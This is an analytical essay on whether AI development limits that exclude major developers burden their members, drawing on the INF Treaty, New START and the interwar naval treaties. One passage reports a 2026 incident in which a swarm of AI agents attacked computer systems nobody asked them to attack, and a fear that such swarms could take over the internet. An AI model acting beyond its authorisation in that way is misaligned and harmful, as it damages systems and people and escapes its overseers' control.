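# Do AI agreements that leave out major developers put one-sided burdens on their members?

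## What the one-sided burden objection says

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between states to restrict the building, training, release or use of AI systems. So far they are mainly proposals. Some would bind only two states (a bilateral limit) or a small group (a plurilateral limit), leaving other states unrestricted.

Suppose states A and B agree that no developer in their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run such models). State C has the chips and engineers to exceed that limit, but it never signs. Two years later, A and B have kept to the limit, and C may have the strongest AI systems in the world.

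The one-sided burden objection is that A and B should not accept such a limit, because it would weaken them relative to C. In American politics C is usually China, and the limit is often a domestic slowdown without a treaty, which raises the same worry about one country acting alone. President Trump's version, quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, is "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports Johnson's remark for the Chinese state-linked Global Times, alongside Chinese experts who think that both American camps, for and against slowing, mainly want to contain China.

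Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The limit costs its parties AI capability that they would otherwise have had.
2. The outsider does not slow down.
3. A state's security depends on how its AI capability compares with that of other states.
4. The parties lose more by falling back against the outsider than they gain in safety.

Someone can accept most of this objection and still want a limit, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in the same paragraph argues for slowing down. He shares the worry about relative position but thinks some slowing is worth the drawbacks.

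### What would confirm or refute each premise

How much capability developers lose under a limit is partly an empirical question, and similar-sounding limits can differ a great deal. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a much stronger new model to improve its next ones. His company has also delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put both into a forecasting model. In the model, the waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. These estimates come from one group's model and have wide error bars, and nobody has yet observed a real limit for long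 enough to check them. If they are even roughly right, the first premise is close to false for some limits and plainly true for others.

An older reply holds that the burden is negligible. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold, worth one or two years, and judged the effect of safety rules on the race so small that "even the sign is uncertain". This reply applies to safety regulation but not to a cap on training runs, because a cap that limits anything leaves its parties with less capability than they would otherwise have.

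The second premise holds if the outsider's models keep improving at the same rate after the limit begins, and fails if they slow down. They might slow down because followers make part of their progress by learning from the leader or copying it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to train on and steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that restricting American developers' compute or methods would erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

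Drafting helps the parties only while they are ahead, though, and an outsider that copies nobody can still catch up with a leader that has paused. Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, calculates how long this would take in an essay on restraint, using an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over three halvings to catch up, or somewhat more than two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need nearly seven halvings, or about four and a half years. Carlsmith is discussing a rogue project, but the same arithmetic applies to a state working openly. He expects this kind of progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but notes that AI systems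 doing the research could speed it up.

People assert the third premise far more often than they argue for it. A Lawfare article that criticises the idea of a race that a country must win at all costs quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". Anthropic holds that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for these systems. A lead in models would confirm the premise if it turned into a military or economic advantage that the follower could not undo. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, including permanent dominance by an authoritarian state, and thinks people who worry about AI safety have dismissed it too quickly.

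The evidence could also pose a problem for both sides. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind the American ones and deploying them faster in factories, robots and drones. If that strategy succeeds, a country's relative position matters a lot but depends on how well it uses AI, and a cap on the size of training runs does little to improve or worsen it.

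The fourth premise is a judgment about how the other three weigh against the danger the limit is supposed to reduce. No single observation settles it, but it has a definite structure, which is easier to see once some related complaints are set aside.

### Outsiders, cheaters and leavers

An AI agreement can fail because a major developer never joins, because a member secretly trains an oversized model, or because a member later withdraws. Carlsmith lists hold-outs, secret violation and open defection among the reasons restraint might not work, but people conflate them in debate. "China would never sign" and "China would sign and cheat" are different claims, and a treaty-writer would address them differently.

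The one-sided burden objection is about C, the developer outside the agreement, rather than about broken promises, because it would apply even if every party kept every promise forever. B would never train a secret model or walk out, but C could still train whatever it liked, and A and B would still lose ground to it.

This is also why verification, the means by which parties check on one another, addresses only cheating by members. Inspectors who count B's chips can tell A whether B is keeping to the ceiling. C promised nothing, so inspectors have no compliance to check and C has no need to hide anything. A's intelligence services may still find out how fast C is moving, but that would not slow C down.

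Verification also can't stop a member from leaving. Inspectors can raise the alarm on the day B expels them, but they can't keep B in the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on rules built into AI chips, models two blocs that can each join an agreement or race. It notes that an agreement resting on verification alone may look less stable because a party could defect suddenly, and that if key states found this plausible, such agreements would become "unstable and dangerous". Carlsmith suspects that trust would need to be backed by a threat, such as cyber or physical attacks on the data centres of a party that breaks out, and he acknowledges that this would itself risk war.

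In the two-bloc model, the agreement's success is part of what keeps parties in it. The more it cuts the chance of catastrophe, the more a party loses by leaving. This gives B, a member, a reason to stay. It gives C a weaker reason to join, because C gets some of the benefit of A's and B's restraint without joining. A party that leaves also becomes an outsider, but the others at least had a chance to plan for that when they wrote the treaty.

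### Losing ground and being worse off

Suppose A had a twelve-month lead over C, meaning that it would reach a given capability twelve months before C, and the limit cuts that lead to five months. A has suffered a relative loss of seven months, but not necessarily an absolute loss, because A also cares about the limit's purpose. If unrestricted racing carried a serious chance of a disaster that would have hit A too, A can lose those seven months and still be safer than it would have been with no agreement.

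The comparison fits on one line. Let $r_0$ be the chance of catastrophe without the limit and $r_1$ the chance with it. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be what A's position in the world is worth to it, in each case, if no catastrophe comes, and count a catastrophe as zero. A gains from the limit when

$$(1-r_1)\,s_1 > (1-r_0)\,s_0.$$

A government that thinks the limit cuts the risk from 20% to 10% should accept it even if its position loses up to about 11% of its value. A government that thinks the cut is from 2% to 1% should accept a loss of at most about 1%. (These figures are illustrative.) Much of the disagreement over the objection seems to be about $r_0$, the risk without the limit, even when it is framed as a disagreement about China. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will find almost any relative loss too large, and showing them that the loss is smaller than they feared would do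 little to persuade them.

The outsider affects this line in two ways. If C carries on, A's position gets worse, so $s_1$ falls. If C also builds the dangerous system itself, the risk hardly drops, so $r_1$ stays near $r_0$ and A gets very little in return for its burden. The argument therefore depends most on the second premise.

### When restraint pays even alone

Carlsmith gives an example in which your country and a rival are racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If your country builds it and the rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction drops to 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between those two.

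When the rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so restraint can easily be the better choice even if nobody enforces it. The choice depends on how a state values a world that its rival leads. If a state values a world it leads at 1, a world the rival leads at $v$, and the mixed outcome halfway between (the halfway point is an assumption added to Carlsmith's figures), then rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth $0.9 \times (1+v)/2$. Holding back is therefore better unless the state thinks so badly of the rival's world that $v$ is one ninth or less.

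But that rival holds back, and an outsider has not promised to. If the danger comes from whoever builds first, A's restraint only changes who that is. By Carlsmith's numbers, A swaps a 50% chance of extinction for a 60% chance and gets a worse world if people survive. In this case the objection is right, and A should not restrain itself unless it can bring C in or slow it down.

A state can still benefit from abstaining alone when building the system creates a danger of its own. The clearest case is a purely local harm, such as a model that wrecks its own developer's networks. A state that doesn't build the model avoids that harm, whatever C does. Carlsmith mentions a less obvious case in passing, where each project adds its own risk. Suppose the two projects in his example would fail independently, and either failure kills everyone. If both countries build, the chance of survival is half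 of 40%, or 20%. If only the rival builds, it is 40%. Scored as before, A does better to abstain even against a rival at full speed, provided that $v$ is above one third. Abstaining would still mean a less welcome world order, and the case for it weakens the more the two projects would fail for the same reasons.

A danger can cross this line as AI systems become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, causing minimal economic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. A country that had built nothing of the kind would then suffer along with the builder. So a type of failure that at first gives a country reason to hold back even if others don't can later become one that it can do little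 to prevent by holding back alone.

A state with a lead can also slow down by no more than its margin, so that it never falls behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", where a state slows down knowing that others will pass it. The objection has little force against burning a lead but a good deal against dropping out. However, leads are short. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that a deal with China is likely necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. Although he strongly advocates slowing down, he would act on the objection as a last resort. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible "without losing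 to China".

Outsiders also differ systematically from members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would rate the danger about as highly as the danger of nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, the states that stay out are likely to include those that rate it lower, and Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless of what others do. The example of two countries that would both rather go slow doesn't describe such an outsider.

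### The major developers in late 2026

A major developer here means a state whose companies or laboratories can train AI models at or near the most capable level. The United States and China clearly qualify. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and China has developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also treats these two states as "the primary actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement".

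Beyond the clearest cases, which countries count as major developers depends on how close to the leaders they must be. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Emirati-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Taken at face value, that would place the United Arab Emirates level with China. But Bellamy was judging his own institute's product while arguing against an industry-wide freeze, so it is safer to treat the Emirates as a possible major developer than as an established one. Canada is somewhat further behind, since the same report places its developer Cohere in the middle of the field. Bellamy objects that a freeze would lock in the gap and hand the market to today's leaders. A state whose developers are behind therefore has a reason to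 stay outside an agreement that limits AI development, even if it agrees about the danger.

No binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) appears to be in force between any of these states. The closest arrangement is the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Center for American Progress had cautioned against expecting a treaty from that month's talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the American account of the dialogue as of November, which included sharing methods for testing models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but no cap on development.

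## The INF Treaty, which bound two powers and left China free

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is close to a real case of A, B and C. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. China, which had not signed the treaty, later built well over a thousand of them, and in 2017 an American admiral told Congress that he had none to counter them.

### What the two sides gave up

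Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect the following June. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not ban missiles fired from ships or aircraft (Congressional Research Service, 2017), and much of the later argument depends on that exemption.

In 1979 NATO, worried about new Soviet missiles, agreed to host new American ones while supporting talks to limit such weapons. The talks at first covered only Europe, but the negotiators later extended them to the whole world, according to the treaty profile by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group). The wider scope benefited China, because some of the Soviet missiles were in Asia within range of it. It also meant that the United States could not keep a stock of these missiles for the Pacific.

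The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles, more than twice the American total of 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each side declared what it had, and inspectors from the other side then checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits to former missile sites. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. All the declared missiles were gone by 31 May 1991, and the right to inspect expired ten years later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001). After that, each government had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence, so when the United States came to suspect Russia of cheating, it had no right to send inspectors.

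### China's missiles and Admiral Harris's testimony

China's missile build-up started in the mid-1990s. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later counted more than 2,000 Chinese ballistic and cruise missiles, the largest and most varied ground-launched arsenal in the world. About 95% of them would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF Treaty* quotes these figures but argues that they are a poor reason for the United States to withdraw.

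The best-known version of the complaint comes from Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific. In April 2017 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that 90% of China's land-based missiles were of a type the treaty banned. Senator Tom Cotton asked how many he had, and Harris replied "I have none, sir", as Fox News' *Adm. Harris: US should renegotiate decades-old arms treaty* reported.

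The 90% figure describes the make-up of China's force, although people often quote it as a measure of America's loss. Taiwan, Japan and the American bases in the western Pacific all lie within 5,500 km of China, so China had strong reason to build missiles of this range regardless of what the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed. The treaty stopped the United States from answering with the same kind of weapon. The second premise of the one-sided burden objection holds here, because China was outside the treaty and did not slow down.

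Harris wanted to renegotiate the treaty rather than break it, and said in the same hearing that "we adhere to the INF treaty religiously, as we should", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM boss says INF treaty is outdated*.

### The attempt to widen the treaty in 2007

Russia had made the same complaint ten years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that Russian military leaders wanted to leave the treaty so they could deploy intermediate-range missiles against neighbours such as China. They also presented withdrawal as a response to American missile defences in Europe. Both parties therefore felt the burden, and for a while they tried to address it by bringing other countries into the treaty.

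On 25 October 2007 the two governments issued a joint statement, which they circulated at the UN General Assembly as *Letter dated 26 October 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (United Nations, 2007). It reaffirmed the treaty and called for a global ban on the missiles the treaty covered. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from that March had suggested that China might consider a Russian proposal, given its responsible part in the talks on North Korea. At a later summit in Sochi the two governments agreed to a high-level dialogue on missile threats from other countries. No global ban followed, and China never joined the treaty.

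China had little to gain by joining. On the commission's later figures, it would have had to destroy some 1,900 missiles, slightly more than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union got 846 American missiles scrapped in return, but China would have got nothing because the Americans and Russians had already destroyed theirs. The ban also would not have covered ships and aircraft, where the United States was strongest. When the idea came up again in 2019, Chinese officials said they opposed making the treaty multilateral and described their missiles as defensive.

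China also opposed the American withdrawal. The commission's explanation was that the treaty suited China as long as it bound only other countries, as the title of the Washington Free Beacon's *China Opposes U.S. Withdrawal From Missile Treaty to Keep Advantage* suggests.

### Why the United States left in 2019

The United States' official reason for leaving was a Russian missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The State Department found Russia in violation in its compliance reports for every year from 2014 to 2017. In the lecture *The INF Treaty*, Brookes (2019) says that Russia had reportedly deployed at least one operational battalion of the missile by 2017, and that American and NATO officials hardly disagreed about the violation. Russia answered that an American missile-defence site in Romania could launch Tomahawk cruise missiles, which would also have broken the treaty. Brookes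 regards this charge as hypothetical and probably a distraction. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and left in August.

In the previous section's terms, Russia was a cheater and China was an outsider. In the lecture, as published by the Heritage Foundation, Brookes calls the Russian violation "only half of the story" and China the other problem. How much did each problem matter?

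The timing suggests that China was not the main cause of the American withdrawal. China's build-up gave the United States a reason to want the banned missiles again, but that alone was not enough to drive it out, since it stayed in the treaty for some two decades after the build-up began. Russia's breach also gave Washington a legal reason to leave, which China could not have done because it had made no promise to break. The United States would probably not have left in 2019 if Russia had complied, and it might well have left even if China had no such missiles, because it would still have been bound by limits that the only other party was violating.

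The two problems may also have been connected. Russian generals wanted missiles to counter China years before Washington accused Russia of building the 9M729. If that wish played any part in Russia's decision to build it, China's position outside the treaty contributed to Russia's violation. The only evidence for this here is the order of events, and Russia had other motives, including American missile defences.

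### How large the burden was

Critics of the China argument reply that the United States could reach the same targets from the sea and the air while the treaty was in force. The National Interest quotes Gregory Kulacki, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who calls the case for leaving "dubious". He points out that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's, and that Chinese strategists already believed the United States had superior conventional forces.

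The American ground launcher built after 2019 strongly supports this reply. Called Typhon, it is a modified version of the navy's Mk-41 and fires Tomahawks, which the navy had long carried at sea. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military analyst, criticized the withdrawal in the newspaper Vzglyad, saying that while the treaty lasted, universal launchers of this class could stand only on ships. His criticism also shows how narrow the American sacrifice had been, since the United States had the missile and the launcher but could not put them on land.

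Basing the missiles on land has some advantages. A ship has to leave to rearm, whereas a Typhon battery can stay in one country for years, and an ally can see that it is there. Harris told senators in 2018 that the treaty put American forces "at a disadvantage in the western Pacific", the Washington Free Beacon reported. But land launchers need a government willing to host them. Experts cited by Chinese state media say that launchers on small islands are hard to hide, move and resupply, and resupply was also a problem in American war games, according to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026).

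So the first premise of the objection was true of the INF Treaty, but the burden was much smaller than "90% against none" suggests. This was luck as much as design, because the Americans had a good substitute for what they gave up. Parties to an AI agreement might not have one. A cap on the size of training runs would still let them use existing models more widely, but a broad ban on advanced AI would leave them with much less to use instead.

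### Missiles deployed since the treaty ended

After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States took nearly five years to deploy a launcher abroad that the treaty would have banned. The first Typhon launcher went to the Philippines in 2024 and had been there for more than 30 months by October 2026, Military Times reports. Its Tomahawk missiles can hit land targets up to 1,000 miles (1,600 km) away, so parts of China are within range. In May 2026, soldiers fired the Typhon there for the first time and hit a target nearly 400 miles away. Washington had already announced in February that it would send the Philippines more launchers (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

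Japan hosted a Typhon from August to November 2025 and again from the summer of 2026. In October the Army moved it to an American base on Okinawa for storage. Officials say the stay is not permanent but have set no end date. Global Times' *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost* calls the practice of leaving launchers behind after exercises "salami-slicing". The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026) reports that Japan has also deployed its own ground-launched missile, the Type-25, with a range of about 1,000 km. Japan was never a party to the INF Treaty, so it could have built this missile at any time, even while the treaty was in force.

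In Europe, the American and German governments agreed in 2024 to station an American battalion with Tomahawks and other long-range missiles in Germany in 2026. The Pentagon cancelled the plan in May 2026 after President Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz fell out over the war in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported that Germany decided two months later to buy Tomahawks and station them on its own territory. Germany and Britain also plan a ground-launched missile with a range of more than 2,000 km, but many experts do not expect it before 2035, according to Anadolu's *How Germany plans to fill deterrence gap after US shelves Tomahawk deployment*. Vladimir Putin had warned that Russia would feel free to deploy its own missiles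 of the formerly banned ranges if Tomahawks came to Germany, according to Gazeta.ru (2026). Russia has already used one such missile in war, firing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

The Americans deployed to Asia first, which is consistent with the view that China mattered to them. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a quarrel over Iran kept them from sending a battalion to Germany.

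The commission's report suggested that Russia might place intermediate-range missiles near China once the treaty was gone, and that this could help the United States by souring relations between the two. That forecast has done badly so far. In September 2026 Moscow and Beijing were both protesting to Japan about the same American launcher, Vzglyad reported. Leaving the treaty let the United States counter China's missiles, but it also freed Russia, which the treaty had bound on paper, and gave Russia and China a shared grievance.

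### New START and the demand for three-way talks

The INF Treaty is an awkward test of the objection because the effects of cheating are hard to separate from the effects of leaving China out. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a clearer test. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it expired on 5 February 2026 after a five-year extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

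New START also had compliance problems. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Just after the treaty expired, Trump said Russia had been "grossly" violating it, yet Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered.

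In public, it justified its policy with the one-sided burden objection, citing China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that an arrangement that ignored China's build-up "will undoubtedly leave the United States and our allies less safe", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

China replied that its nuclear arsenal was much too small for it to join. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called China's nuclear forces "of a totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia and said that China would not take part in disarmament talks "at this stage". Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, also cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that China had at least 600 warheads and had added about 100 a year since 2023.

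Both governments can use those figures. At about 100 more warheads a year, China would need nine or ten years to reach 1,550, even counting every warhead it has, deployed or not. Putin's offer was for one year, so China might have added only about 100 while it lasted. The United States has to weigh that against losing the ceiling on Russia, which Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the Americans, credits with having held back any Russian build-up. The American case gets stronger if the United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time, because the total it faces then grows while its own number stays fixed. That is a good argument against accepting 1,550 for another decade, but it does not seem to rule out one more year.

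Nobody has been under a limit since the expiry. Russian and American officials agreed in Abu Dhabi that talks should start soon, and on 23 and 24 February the Americans met first the Russians and then the Chinese in Geneva, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg (2026). Russia wants any new deal to account for the British and French arsenals. Once the Americans could refuse a two-party treaty because it left out China, Russia could use the same argument against a three-party treaty without Britain and France. Each added state has a smaller arsenal and less reason to accept a cap.

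On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of its kind. In point four of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

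People who support the American demand can say that it got China into a three-way nuclear dialogue. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is more skeptical, because all three countries already belonged to a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France that has met since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and no actual negotiations are under way in any format. It proposes that all five countries freeze their forces at their present size while the United States and Russia work on a successor to New START. This would cap China's forces without making the United States and Russia wait for China, but China would have to accept a seemingly permanent inferior position for as long as the freeze lasted.

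There are slight signs of what China might want in return. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. One omission is thin evidence of a change of policy, and Trump's account that morning suggests China has not dropped the condition. He told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do.

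## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and their clauses about outsiders

Two of the naval treaties between the world wars had an escalator clause, which let the parties raise a limit in response to an outsider's buildup while keeping the rest of the treaty. The parties used one in 1938 because of Japan, which had helped found the treaty system but had since left it. The INF Treaty and New START had no such clause, so a government that felt burdened by their limits as an outsider built up its forces could only accept the burden or leave.

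### The five powers of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage limits. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the members could not start building new ones for ten years.

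The American and Japanese navies each had a calculation in which one point of the ratio could decide a war. According to *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, by the naval historian Alan Zimm, some Japanese strategists had wanted 10:7 instead of 10:6. They assumed that an attacking fleet had to be 50% larger than the defender, and at 10:7 the American fleet would be only 43% larger. One American rule of thumb was that a fleet lost 10% of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its base. After 3,000 miles, 10 against 7 would become 7 against 7, and 10 against 6 would become 7 against 6, which still left the Americans a slight edge.

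The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a party could build. According to publisher Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, France and Japan used these gaps during the 1920s to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

Germany and Soviet Russia were outside the 1922 Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles already restricted the German navy, as HistClo's *Washington Naval Confrence (1921-22)* notes, and the United States did not yet recognise the Soviet government. The second premise of the one-sided burden objection is that there is a capable outsider that does not slow down. That hardly applied in 1922, because the treaty's five parties were the major naval powers of the day.

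Under the clauses about non-members, a party could not build them a warship that exceeded the treaty's limits, had to tell the other parties about any warship it did build for them, and could not sell or give its own warships to any foreign navy. If circumstances changed and a party felt less secure, it could call a conference, but it could not exceed its own limits unless the others agreed.

### The safeguard of 1930

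In 1930 the five powers met in London to close gaps in the 1922 treaty. The resulting treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. These limits were in Part III, which France and Italy did not accept, so they bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan got better terms than in 1922, with equality in submarines and about 70% of the American total across all the categories combined.

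Britain now had two neighbours that could build as many cruisers as they wanted. The New Zealand Herald editorial *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) traces the first escalator clause to this problem and to the risk of conflict in the Mediterranean.

Article 21 applied if a party judged that its security was "materially affected by new construction of any Power" outside Part III. That party would tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and was then "entitled to make such increase". The other two could add tonnage proportionally in the same categories.

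A party did not have to prove anything or wait for consent, so an outsider could not trap it under the limit. The right to a proportionate increase also kept the balance among Britain, the United States and Japan. But if a French building programme led Britain to build more cruisers, the United States and Japan could do the same in the Pacific, where no French programme threatened them.

### The escalator clauses of 1936

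Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system when the Washington and London treaties expired at the end of 1936. On 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March. Italy stayed out too, for political reasons that, in the Herald's view, had little to do with ships.

The new treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the earlier limits on each navy's total tonnage. It limited the size and guns of each ship, banned building the heaviest cruisers until 1943, and required each party to give four months' notice before starting a ship. Japan's absence probably explains much of this retreat, since a tonnage ratio was of little use without the country it was meant to restrain.

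Four provisions allowed for outsiders or for surprises:

| Provision | What set it off | What the parties could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, on battleship guns | A party to the 1922 treaty (in practice Japan or Italy) failed to accept the new 14-inch limit by April 1937 at the latest | Mount 16-inch guns, with no further procedure |
| Article 6, on cruisers | Any power's cruiser building materially affected a party's security, in that party's opinion | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons after notifying the others |
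| Article 25, on ships over the limits | A non-party authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine that broke the limits | Exceed the limits after notice and three months of consultation |
| Article 26, on other changes | Any other change of circumstances affected a party's security | Change the current year's building programme after three months, but stay within the size limits |

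The gun limit was the simplest of these because it did not depend on what an outsider built. Japan refused to accept 14 inches, so the limit became 16. Article 25 was harder to use because it required knowing what another country was building. Its remedy was also meant to be proportionate, so a party could depart from the limits only "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary". The parties had to spend the three months trying to keep the departures small.

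Japan and Italy could join the 1936 treaty at any time, because it was open to any country that had signed the 1930 treaty. Germany and the Soviet Union had not signed the earlier treaty, so Britain negotiated with them separately.

### Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union

In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British naval strength if it followed the rules of the Washington and London treaties, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. Germany had already begun its first new battleship since 1918 when the agreement was signed. Britain accepted a German fleet that Versailles did not allow in exchange for a limit on its size. Three years later a member of Parliament asked how the agreement fitted with Versailles, and the minister replied only that a naval treaty with Germany had existed for some years.

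In 1937 Britain made further agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that limited ship size much as the 1936 treaty did. It also negotiated one with Poland. These three countries did not join the main treaty and had no agreement with the United States or France, but their battleships were subject to the same 35,000-ton limit. That left Japan and Italy, which were both building battleships in early 1938 without having accepted the new limits. Italy accepted them that December.

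### How the limit rose in 1938

On 7 February 1938 the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships over the treaty limits (Hansard, 1938). An MP's question that day mentioned battleships of 43,000 tons. Two days earlier the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo had each delivered a note demanding assurances. According to the summary of the British note in Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits if it did not give these assurances by 20 February.

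Japan had no duty to tell them anything. It replied eight days before the deadline and refused to disclose its plans.

The evidence that Japan was exceeding the limits consisted of estimates by well-placed people, but nobody had measured a ship. In January the American naval attaché in Tokyo had reported two battleships under construction, of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". His British, German and French colleagues guessed 45,000, the Italian 46,000 or more, and the Soviet barely over 35,000, according to an essay by NavWeaps. In private the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach of the limits by an outsider, and he relied on Japan's refusal to answer.

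Hull would have preferred to act under Article 26, which did not require establishing any fact about Japanese ships. But on its plain wording, that article only let a party change its building programme, and he wanted bigger battleships. He gave way and, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, proposed wording to address the lack of an established fact, saying that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

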